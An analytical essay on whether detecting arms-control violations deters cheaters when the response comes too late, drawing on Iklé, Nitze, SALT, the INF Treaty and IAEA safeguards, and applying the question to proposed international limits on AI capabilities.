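# Whether detecting a treaty violation deters it when no one can respond in time

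## Iklé's question and the race between violation and response

In an arms-control agreement, states promise to limit or give up certain weapons, or the tests and factories that lead to them. Because they rarely trust one another, much of the work goes into verification, in which they check on each other through satellites, seismometers, declarations and inspections. A state that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks the others will do little about it, or that it will have finished by the time they act. The usual case for verification overlooks this, because it assumes that a state which expects to be caught will not cheat.

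If a forbidden project is quick, a state may be able to finish it before others can respond. Suppose a state can build a banned weapon in six months, but its rivals would need a year to notice, agree on what they had seen, and act. The prospect of being caught might still deter the state, depending on what its rivals could do to a country that already has the weapon and whether the state believes they would do it. Analysts of nuclear treaties have argued over this for decades, and people who design agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue over it too. Some think that only detection in time deters. Others rely on punishment afterwards, and a third group trusts neither and wants agreements that make violation impossible or nearly so.

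### What follows detection

Fred Charles Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, framed the problem in the way people still discuss it. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) considers the likelihood that the risk of detection will not deter a would-be violator unless he also fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. *After Detection—What?* (Iklé 1961), a version for a wider readership published in *Foreign Affairs* that January, was mainly concerned with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001), which quotes the article at length, notes that John Kennedy was then about to replace Dwight Eisenhower as president, after a campaign in which a supposed Soviet lead in missiles had been a central issue.

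Iklé complained that the debate focused on how to detect violations. He argued that only the political and military consequences of a violation determine whether the violator comes out ahead. Even an inspection system that is very likely to catch a breach will not deter a nation that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", as Roberts quotes him. A violator discourages a reaction by making the injured party (the state that kept the agreement and suffers from the breach) afraid or unwilling to act. It circumvents one by preparing so that the reaction harms nothing important, for instance by stockpiling goods ahead of an embargo. It absorbs one when it suffers the penalty and the violation is still worth it. Iklé therefore wanted governments to study how an opponent might escape punishment as well as detection.

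Opponents of arms control later quoted Iklé's title as a rhetorical question, implying that nothing comes after detection and that treaties with adversaries are therefore a delusion. Roberts objects that Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, meant the question seriously and worked through possible answers. The 1960 memorandum covers four.

Iklé first considered world opinion. He doubted that indignation abroad would quickly lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator, partly because "memory is so short". He also thought the public would need evidence that seemed authoritative and impartial to become indignant, and this has proved harder to provide than he foresaw. By 2001, according to Roberts, many friends of the United States regarded it as an unreliable witness, partly because the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of chemical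 and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia and failed to convince them. Roberts adds that allies must also find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to sign up for punitive measures.

The 1961 article next discusses the injured country's own political reaction, together with economic sanctions. Iklé gave these a role but expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, who are likelier to cheat. He also predicted that sanctions would be hard to keep up, because the injured government has other long-term business that would soon look more promising than a campaign over "an accomplished evasion". International organisations might help to sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. He concluded that political and economic measures would probably not hold up without military ones.

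Military measures come in two kinds, and most of the argument depends on the difference. Restorative measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the treaty. If one side tests in secret, for example, the other resumes its own tests and catches up. Iklé thought the threat of such measures was a weak deterrent, because an undetected violation gives the violator an advantage, while a detected one only returns it to where it would have been without the treaty. The violator can gain but not lose, and Iklé put the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The injured party may also detect the violation but be unable to respond, which is better still for the violator.

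Sometimes the injured party cannot restore the balance in kind, or would not want to. Roberts's example is the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States unilaterally abandoned its biological arsenal in 1969, sees little or no value in threatening to retaliate with such weapons, and was not going to rebuild the arsenal because Russia had cheated.

Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than it would have been without any treaty. For Iklé, the punishment was a change of policy, since Roberts notes that the threat of mutual assured destruction ruled out punitive military action. Proof of a violation should remove the injured party's doubts about the kind of state it faces. The injured party would then abandon negotiated restraint and spend on arms at a level meant to deter the aggression it now had reason to fear. A state considering cheating would have to weigh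 its short-term gain against a possible long-term military setback.

Punishing a violation also hurts the punisher. Iklé wrote that those who want to prevent violations must show an "evident determination to make a double sacrifice", taking on a greater economic burden for defence and risking a step-up in military competition. That is a lot to ask of a country that signed the treaty to escape both. He expected the doves of his day to resist military measures because they believed these raised the risk of nuclear war, and he was pessimistic about the whole programme.

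Forty years later, Roberts counted more than thirty arms-control measures that the United States had joined, along with commissions, review conferences and inspectorates that Iklé had not anticipated, but still judged that the problem had hardly changed. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) examined four cases between 1919 and 2009 and found that fear of detection and response had not prevented the violations in any of them, though they looked only at agreements that somebody had broken.

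### The race against the clock

The consequences Iklé describes differ in severity and in how soon they arrive, and for a project that can be finished quickly, the timing can matter more.

Breakout is the run from starting a forbidden project, secretly or openly, to holding the capability that the agreement forbids. Breakout time, T, is how long the run takes. Detection delay, D, is the time from the start of the violation until others know of it with enough confidence to act. Response time, R, is the time from that moment until a response takes effect, and it includes the time that governments spend making up their minds. Detection is timely if

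D + R < T

and late otherwise, in which case the violator holds the finished capability before the response bites. Subtracting R from both sides gives D < T − R. The quantity on the right is the response window, the period within which detection must come if a response is to work.

If a project has a breakout time of 12 months and a response takes 4, the violation must be discovered within 8 months for the response to take effect in time. Discovery after 6 months leaves 2 months to spare. Discovery after 9 months is too late, because the response takes effect in month 13. If a quarrel among the governments concerned lengthens the response time to 12 months, even a breach reported on its first day is reported too late. Better detection cannot solve that problem, which requires either a faster response or a treaty that lengthens the breakout time.

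None of these quantities is fixed. R depends on the response. A government can expel diplomats in a day, while trade sanctions may need a year or more before they hurt, so the same discovery can come in time for expulsions but too late for sanctions. D depends on how much proof the others demand, so requiring the impartial and authoritative evidence Iklé wanted makes D longer. R also tends to grow with the number of governments that must agree. Roberts observes that in treaties with many parties, a given breach may pose little or no threat to most of them, and they behave accordingly.

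The violator also has some control over T. Secret work is usually slower, with fewer people and smaller sites, so secrecy tends to lengthen both D and T, and the outcome depends on which grows more. A state that breaks out openly gives up concealment, lets D fall to almost nothing, and bets that T is shorter than R.

The time available for a response also depends on where a treaty draws its line. Roberts points out that the boundary between permitted and forbidden work is murky in some fields, especially biology, and that states have substantial latent capabilities in their civilian industry. The more work a state may lawfully do in advance, the less time it needs to finish after breaking the treaty. Iklé's own example, the test ban, is unusual because a nuclear explosion is over in an instant and nobody can interrupt it. Turning the results into better weapons takes time, and a response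 can overtake the violator only during that stage.

### Denial, punishment and the size of the penalty

How much late detection weakens deterrence depends on how the threat was meant to deter. A 1964 U.S. Naval Institute article describes the aim of deterrence as getting an enemy to decide that the risks and possible losses of a step "exceed its potential gains or advantages". Around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder named two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial reduces the expected gains by making an act likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment raises the expected losses by threatening harm afterwards, even if the act succeeds. A strong vault deters a bank robber by denial, and the threat of prison does so by punishment.

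Timely detection allows both denial and punishment, since the other parties can stop the project or cancel the advantage it would bring, and can also penalize the violator. After late detection, they can only punish. Iklé's restorative measures count as denial if they work in time. If they come late, the violator keeps a lead until the others catch up.

Simple arithmetic shows the effect of losing denial. Let G be what the completed violation is worth to the violator, compared with keeping the agreement. Let p be the probability that others detect it, and C the penalty the violator expects if they do. C includes doubt about the threat, so a penalty of 200 that the violator thinks has an even chance of being imposed counts as 100.

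Suppose first that detection, when it comes, is timely, and that the response denies the gain. With probability 1 − p nobody notices and the violator gets G. With probability p it gets nothing and pays C. On average, violating is worth (1 − p)G − pC. That is less than zero, so that the violation does not pay, when

C > G(1 − p)/p.

Suppose instead that detection is late. The violator now gets G whether or not anyone notices, and pays C if someone does. Violating is worth G − pC on average, and deterrence needs

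C > G/p.

With G set at 100, the penalty must exceed the following amounts.

| Probability of detection (p) | Detection timely, gain denied | Detection late, gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 111 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

The two columns differ by 100 in every row because G/p minus G(1 − p)/p is always G. A late response therefore raises the penalty needed for deterrence by the full value of the prize, however good the detection. When detection is unlikely, the penalty must be very large anyway, and lateness adds only a ninth to it at p = 0.1. When detection is nearly certain, lateness accounts for almost all of the required penalty. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 removes the need for a penalty if the response comes in time. If the response comes late, the same improvement lowers the required penalty only from 111 to 100, which is the lowest that better detection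 can make it.

Iklé's doubts about restorative measures follow directly from the first formula. A measure that only restores the old balance sets C at zero. At p = 0.9, the violator can then expect to gain 0.1 × 100 = 10 from cheating, and the expected gain stays positive for any p below 1. Offsetting that gain of 10 requires a penalty of more than 11.

However, restoration leaves the violator no worse off only if the treaty was worth nothing to it. If the violator values the treaty at 20 more than unrestrained competition, the treaty's collapse is itself a penalty of 20. That is enough to deter it at p = 0.9 without further punishment, but not at p = 0.8, where the threshold is 25. Iklé's cheater, who breaks even when caught, is a state that never gained much from the treaty. Such states exist, and Roberts says bluntly that some sign agreements intending to cheat, but not all signatories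 are like this.

Nobody knows D beforehand, so a would-be violator faces some chance a of timely detection and some chance b of late detection. The violator keeps the gain unless detection is timely and suffers the penalty in both cases, so deterrence requires C > G(1 − a)/(a + b). If the overall chance of detection is 0.9 and splits evenly between the two, the penalty must exceed 100 × 0.55/0.9, or about 61. This is halfway between the 11 required if all detection is timely and the 111 required if all of it is late. A government that speeds up its decisions turns some late detections into timely ones, which lowers the penalty needed for deterrence even if the government cannot be sure of responding in time.

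Verification can also reduce what a violator gains by cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 report on short-notice inspections of places where a party may be cheating, offers a framework in which such measures affect both the probability of detection and the value of evasion to the evader. A violator that must scatter its work over small hidden sites has to spend resources on concealment and may achieve less. If that cuts G from 100 to 50, the penalty needed after late detection at p = 0.9 falls from 111 to about 56.

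C is the difficult term, and a violator can lower it in each of the three ways Iklé names. Discouraging a reaction makes the penalty less likely, while circumventing or absorbing it reduces the damage. A threatened penalty of 200 is well above the threshold of 111, but if the violator thinks there is only a one-half chance of its being imposed, C is 100 and the threat fails, even though detection was 90 per cent likely. Koch and colleagues warn that violators may make this calculation, judging that the other parties lack the will or the means to respond effectively. The formulas also assume that a violator measures gains and losses on one scale and cares only about the average. For a government that believes its survival depends on the forbidden capability, G may be larger than any penalty others could credibly threaten.

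### Where limits on AI stand

The question arises for AI because developing a new model can take months, while governments take longer to negotiate rules, as Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* observed at the start of December 2026. Governments may be no quicker to agree on a response to a breach. A violator that finished first could copy and hide its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so the other parties might find its gain very hard to reverse.

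As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding international limit on how capable an AI system may be, so this question concerns treaties that nobody has signed. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any such limit, are still at the stage of talking. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to a dialogue about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) covers the channel for AI incidents that came with it.

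In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and does not limit what the systems can do, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without monitoring or agreed consequences, p is negligible and there is no C. VOA also reported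 that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Other governments want more. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to promote a "Manchester Charter" of shared principles for keeping AI under human control. Al Bayan describes the charter as a proposal that has not become a binding agreement and that seeks agreed limits on risk without halting development. On 1 December, European Union ministers were still calling for the launch of a global agreement, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News in *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

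The Council of Europe drew up a treaty on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit AI capabilities. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The effort to negotiate a legally binding treaty on them recently suffered a setback, which Goldberg discussed with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

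Some of the pressure for limits comes from the companies they would bind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and capability thresholds that no developer should pass without showing that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI also complains that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and says that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt its competitive position.

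## The view that only detection in time deters

Paul Nitze gave this view its standard wording when he told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Nitze had led the American delegation when talks on medium-range missiles opened in 1981. The talks produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The quotation is from *Presidential Report to the Congress* by David Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked for the Senate committee that handled arms-control treaties.

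Nitze's definition expresses D + R < T in words, with T ending when the breach becomes militarily significant. That may be long after the first illegal missile leaves the factory. The definition also requires the response to deny the violator the benefit of the breach, so a penalty that leaves the violator with its gain is not enough.

Nitze thought this kind of verification also deterred violations. In a speech to the National Press Club a week after the treaty was signed, he argued that "our ability to detect and respond to violations serves to deter the other side" (the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, 1988). He paired detection with response, so on his account the other side is deterred by the prospect of paying for a secret programme and then seeing its advantage cancelled.

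He admitted in the same speech that the Soviets might be able to hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. He argued that hidden missiles would not be worth much because the Soviets could not test them, train crews to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing. According to a press report of his Senate testimony, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he said the Soviets could keep up a significant secret force only "at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability". William Colby, a former director of the CIA, similarly told senators that the Soviets could hide a few weapons but that "it is not possible to hide an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

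A partial test came in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, and the Americans learned that Soviet allies had some. The Soviets had not declared 72 of them in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and claimed to have transferred them before the treaty took effect. Hafemeister compares these with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviets destroyed, of which 72 would be about 4 per cent. The US government accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith but still judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security, which is roughly how Nitze's standard would treat the case. The case is not very reassuring about detection, though, because the Americans learned of the missiles from East Germany's announcement.

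### "Adequate" and "effective"

American officials had used a similar standard in the 1970s under another name. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in Allan Krass's 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces its history. President Nixon instructed his delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to seek "adequate" verification. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk "in time for the United States to respond effectively". In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

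The Reagan administration brought back "effective" as a deliberately tougher word. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, describes the change as a new emphasis on on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms-control director, kept the requirement to detect real threats in time and added that treaties should leave fewer ambiguous situations. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added to Nitze's definition a requirement that verification reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

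Krass thought the new word was little more than a way for the administration to break with its predecessors. He is right about timing, because both standards require a response in time to counter the violation. They differ on smaller breaches, where a late response does no military harm but the evidence may show what the other government intends.

Americans disagreed about how much those smaller breaches mattered. Krass calls one group "substantive" because its members cared only about violations that could change the military balance. "Legalists" thought that any breach showed whether the other side could be trusted, and that a government that overlooked small breaches would lose credibility on large ones. Krass calls the most suspicious group "metaphysical" and says its theorem is "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". As he points out, this is true of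 anything successfully hidden by anyone, and no inspection system could satisfy people who demand proof that nothing is there.

### How large a breach has to be

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, made the substantive group's best argument when he defended the second SALT treaty. He described a "double bind" in which cheating on a scale small enough to escape notice would "hardly be worth the political risks involved", while cheating on a scale that mattered would show up early enough for the United States to act.

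The argument depends on the arsenals being large. In SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the book, Krass reasons that when both sides have thousands of warheads, a violation must be very large to bring any advantage, so it would take many years, involve many people and be very hard to hide. He criticizes a scenario in which the Soviets conceal 500 multiple-warhead missiles, each 25 to 30 metres long, in ordinary-looking buildings around the country. They would have to assemble, crew and connect all the missiles in secret, and their leaders would then have to risk the country on a surprise attack. Krass concludes that the more a violation matters militarily, the less likely it is to stay secret, and offers this as a working hypothesis until someone produces a plausible counterexample. Large projects can still go unnoticed for a while. Dewey says that American intelligence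 missed the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there.

Brown's double bind also does not cover medium-sized violations. The formula for timely detection, C > G(1 − p)/p, can illustrate this with invented numbers. Deterring a tiny violation worth 1, with a 10 per cent chance of detection, takes a penalty of more than 9. A huge one worth 100, with a 95 per cent chance, takes only about 5, but one worth 20, with a 40 per cent chance, takes more than 30. A political penalty of 10 would deter the tiny and the huge violations but not the medium one. Whether medium-sized violations are the hardest to deter depends on how quickly the chance of detection rises with the size of the project, which differs from treaty to treaty.

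People also disagree about which violations are significant. Krass notes that those who thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring nuclear attack could tolerate quite large shifts in the balance, since each side could still destroy the other. Those who thought superiority brought political influence wanted to detect much smaller changes. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether a given violation had been discovered in time.

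One proposal from the period would have banned the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Its proponents would have accepted verification with a reasonable chance of detecting secret production that exceeded a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. A cheat could then make 1 per cent of the stockpile every year, or about a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium, without reliable detection. Krass calculates that 1 per cent of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Cheating on that scale would probably not have upset the strategic balance, but Brown warned that a president who called such verification adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

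A secret plant making a tonne of plutonium a year needs ten years to reach the threshold. If a response takes two years, inspectors have eight years to find the plant. But if the cheat has no nuclear weapons and its neighbours care about its first bomb, the threshold falls to 8 kilograms, the amount of plutonium international inspectors assume a bomb requires. The same plant makes that much in three days.

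Christopher Ford, an American arms-control official and lawyer, argues in *FMCT Verification* (2009) that in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a violation would become militarily significant almost as soon as it produced a weapon. The standard of timely detection is easier to meet among states that already have large arsenals. Ford estimated that China then had 200 to 300 weapons and thought that secretly making material for another 30 would not entirely upset the balance. For a country with no weapons, material for one or two is a serious matter.

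A total ban makes inspection easier in one respect. Dewey points out that if the Soviets had 800 launchers when the West believed they had 440, halving the force would leave 400 instead of the expected 220, and the West would not know. Under a total ban, any launcher found is a violation. A ban can therefore shorten the detection delay, but it also shortens the breakout time where a single weapon matters.

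### Nuclear safeguards and the monthly visit

In nuclear safeguards, governments have turned timeliness into a schedule. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody is diverting their civilian nuclear material. The agency's model agreement for these countries, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. Paragraph 28 links deterrence to how soon detection comes, giving the aim as "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection".

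The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives figures for three measures used in inspections. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn the material into metal components for a weapon. The timeliness goal is the target time for detecting a diversion, and inspectors plan their visits around it.

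| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds, such as plutonium oxide or fresh plutonium fuel | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
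| Natural and low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In every row the goal is at least as long as the conversion time, which leaves no time to respond. For metal, the goal is three or four times as long.

Suppose a state keeps 8 kilograms of plutonium metal in a store that inspectors visit every 30 days. It removes the metal the day after a visit and makes a weapon component in 7 to 10 days. When the inspectors return and find the plutonium missing, the component has existed for about three weeks. If they instead visited at random times, averaging once a month, they would have about a 28 per cent chance of arriving within ten days of the theft. But they would then have to report to the agency's board, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. If governments need a month to decide and act, the response window is 10 − 30 = −20 days even when inspectors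 discover the theft on the day it happens, so no inspection schedule can meet Nitze's standard here.

The conversion times are worst-case estimates, which assume that the state has already built the facilities to process the metal, tested the procedure with substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. Those preparations can take years, and foreign intelligence or inspectors might notice them well before the plutonium leaves the store. The estimates also exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. Cameras and seals that report remotely can shorten the detection delay. The agency's defenders can fairly say that a would-be violator faces more risk than the table implies, because it cannot be certain that its preparations have gone unnoticed.

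Iraq showed that the danger was real. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

### Timely warning

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who, like Iklé, had worked at RAND, thought the safeguards system failed to ensure "timely warning", a signal early enough for other governments to act before a bomb exists. In *Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976), he argued that a country could lawfully separate and stockpile plutonium under inspection until it was very close to a bomb. Even if inspectors reported every gram accurately, the last step would be too short for anyone to respond. He concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not have easy access to separated plutonium.

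Congress adopted part of this view in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. When another country wants to reprocess U.S.-supplied fuel, American officials must give foremost consideration to whether they would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the country could make a bomb. This test is stricter than an inspection schedule because it takes account of what the other government could do with the material.

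Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, has pressed the objection since. He argues that the IAEA cannot give timely warning where countries store separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or run large plants that make or process them. He thinks the agency should admit that it only monitors such places and cannot safeguard them. Measurement is part of the difficulty. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An uncertainty of 1 per cent in the accounts would come to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so a thief who took plutonium slowly might leave no clear discrepancy for inspectors to find. Agencies reply that they combine the accounts with cameras, seals and design checks. That is a reason to doubt that a thief could take so much, but these measures do not lengthen the ten days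 that remain once he has it.

Wohlstetter and Sokolski agree that detection must be timely but argue that faster inspection cannot make it so. They would keep the material out of states' reach, which lengthens T, the time a state needs to make a bomb. Their objection is strongest for plutonium metal and weakest for natural uranium, which a state must process for months. They also assume that a single bomb is worth having. A state that wants a reliable arsenal needs more material and more time, so a response that comes too late to stop the first weapon may still prevent the arsenal.

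### What late detection is still good for

Inspection has at least two purposes besides deterrence, and late detection can serve both. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that inspection gives the victim of a violation a chance to seek redress, and that a well-designed system reassures those who keep the agreement.

Inspections can reassure the other parties even when they would detect a violation too late to stop it. If inspectors check a store every 30 days and would notice anything missing, a clean report means that nobody had taken material by that visit, so any violation found at the next visit will be at most 30 days old. The other parties cannot rule out a bomb made since the last visit, but they can rule out a secret arsenal built from that store over five years. This may be enough to stop them from starting their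 own programmes out of fear. The assurance would be more useful to a government whose rivals already have large arsenals than to one whose neighbour might build its first bomb.

Detecting a violation also allows the injured party to abandon its own restraint, as Iklé's restorative measures require. Thirty years after the INF Treaty, Russia had begun to deploy a new missile that violated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) listed American options, including building new land-based missiles of the same range, building better missile defences, and doing more to reassure allies. It also reported analysts' warning that leaving arms-control agreements would free Russia too, by removing all constraints on its nuclear forces.

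A late response may also limit the damage. Suppose a secret plant produces enough material for one bomb a month, and the other parties detect it after three months and shut it down after six. The violator has material for six bombs, but the shutdown prevents it from making enough for six more that year and for others in later years. This also helps deterrence, because a violator that expects to end up with 6 weapons has a smaller G than one that expects 60. The difference is unimportant only to a violator that gets most of what it wants from the first weapon.

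Another supposed benefit of a treaty is that it makes a breach easier to recognise, but this helps only people who are willing to recognise one. An advocate of the second SALT treaty, whom Krass quotes, argued that "evidence of non-compliance is a strong signal", since without a treaty there is no agreed barrier for the other side to cross. Krass doubts this because the evidence is often weak and intelligence officials tend to tell their superiors what they already believe. In the 1970s, he writes, officials filtered out ambiguous signs of Soviet cheating, and under Reagan they read similar signs as a pattern of violations.

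Some analysts would accept an agreement for these lesser benefits. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises American officials to admit when effective verification is unattainable, but says they can still pursue the agreement if they judge it to be in the country's interest. That seems reasonable as long as the government does not plan its defences as though the verification worked.

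### The danger of false security

Critics in the 1970s and 1980s thought governments would do that. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator on the Intelligence Committee, argued this in an article called "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?" Reagan's national security adviser sent him the article in October 1983 as background on a critical issue, and the copy is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

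Wallop thought his fellow senators were arguing about the wrong thing. They disputed whether a new Soviet missile differed enough from older ones to count as new under the second SALT treaty, and whether reloading a silo over a few days was "rapid", without appreciating the importance of the reloading itself. The United States had based its strategic policy on the idea that each side had about as many missiles as launchers, but in the summer of 1980 it watched the Soviets practise reloading their silos many times. In Wallop's view, Americans had shaped their military plans around what they hoped the treaties meant.

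He also extended Iklé's argument about why democracies fail to respond. Unless the violator confesses, politicians worry that their evidence will not persuade the public. Many have staked their reputations on the treaty, and a leader who announces a violation has to propose a policy to offset it. This gives officials a motive not to find violations. People who dread acting will take longer to become confident that a breach has occurred, so a government that does not know how it would respond may also detect violations more slowly, however good its satellites are.

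The Heritage Foundation's writers made a similar case against the INF Treaty. Dewey considered it a false assumption of the SALT years that the mere possibility of detection deters violations. Ranger (1987), in *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, compared verification without a response policy to laws without enforcement. He quoted a book by Wallop and Angelo Codevilla, who wrote that American leaders had "no more means and no more will to enforce" a new agreement than the old ones. If that is true, R is infinite, and even immediate detection is useless.

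Ranger proposed settling the response in advance. Congress would fund the weapons needed to answer a violation before one occurred, and each stage of American reductions would wait until the president had certified Soviet compliance and two-thirds of the Senate had agreed. There were precedents. Before accepting the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the Senate required a programme of safeguards that would let the United States respond if the Soviets broke it. In the 1930s Congress authorised replacement battleships that the navy could begin only if another naval power began building first, and the navy eventually built two. Such arrangements remove the time governments spend deciding how to respond. Since both precedents are American, they also suggest that Ranger was too pessimistic about democracies.

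The INF Treaty does not settle the dispute. Ranger warned that without penalties it would invite Soviet non-compliance. But the Soviets destroyed missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, by Hafemeister's count, against 856 for the Americans, and the violations on the official list were mostly sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. Russia did break the treaty, but a generation later. Wallop did not show that treaties had caused the growth in Soviet forces that alarmed him, since the Soviets might have built as much or more without any. Krass suspected that arms control was the real target of such arguments, because no improvement in detection will satisfy a critic who assumes that the threat of detection never deters.

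Still, the complaint applies to any treaty that a government presents as verifiable without saying what it would do about a violation. Ford reports a similar argument about the proposed ban on making nuclear material for weapons. The George W. Bush administration wanted the ban but thought nobody could verify it effectively, and supporters of its position said that admitting this at least avoided "a false sense of security". A party that knows its warning will come late can keep its own defences ready, which it may not do if it expects early warning.

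### The assumption about the gain

In a study published by SIPRI, Krass concluded that, after almost 40 years of arms control, the only workable standard for verification was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately. That is hard to dispute when a party's only response is to restore the old balance, because it cannot do so after the violator has used its advantage. Where a single bomb matters, monthly inspections cannot prevent the response from coming too late.

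The claim that only timely detection deters also assumes that nothing the other parties do after the violation is complete can outweigh the gain. In the earlier example of late detection, with a gain of 100 and a 90 per cent chance of being caught, it assumes that no credible penalty reaches 111. Nitze's definition does not address this assumption, because it counts only responses that deny the violator the benefit. Wallop and Ranger do address it, but they cite evidence only that democracies had not imposed penalties, which leaves open whether a penalty would have worked.

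The assumption is most plausible when the violator stands to gain something very large and permanent, such as a nuclear deterrent that protects a government from invasion. It is less plausible when the gain is a modest advantage over a rival that has other ways to retaliate. Brown did not rely on it throughout. Half of his double bind depends on timely detection, but the other half holds that small cheating is "hardly worth" the political risks, and a violator suffers those political consequences after it is caught, whether or not anyone could have stopped it.

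## The view that punishment afterwards can deter

A government that finishes a forbidden project before anyone can stop it still faces consequences, such as the loss of trade, aid or an alliance, perhaps for years. Those who think punishment can deter argue that a government that expects these losses will sometimes decide against the project, even if it is sure it could finish. To deter such a government, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain.

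M. J. Lippitz and R. S. Strait of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a fuller version of this comparison in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*. In 1989 the United States was pressing for short-notice inspections under a planned treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Lippitz and Strait expected the Soviets to do whatever they could to keep inspections from finding anything, and asked whether inspections might still deter cheating.

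### Four outcomes

An inspected state either complies or cheats, and the inspecting state either responds or does nothing. Lippitz and Strait rank the four outcomes by their value to the inspected state. The best is a violation that goes unanswered (V4), followed by compliance that the other side accepts (V3), a violation that draws a response (V2), and a false accusation against a compliant state (V1). Lippitz and Strait put V2 above V1 because they assume that a state facing punishment would rather have the weapons than not, but they add that swapping the two would not affect their main results. Since only the relative values matter, they set V4 at 1 and V1 at 0.

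The inspecting state responds to a real violation with probability x and leaves a compliant state alone with probability y. Both probabilities depend on the monitoring equipment and on how much evidence the inspecting state wants before it acts. Evidence counts toward x only if it leads to a response, because a violator has little reason to care about evidence that doesn't.

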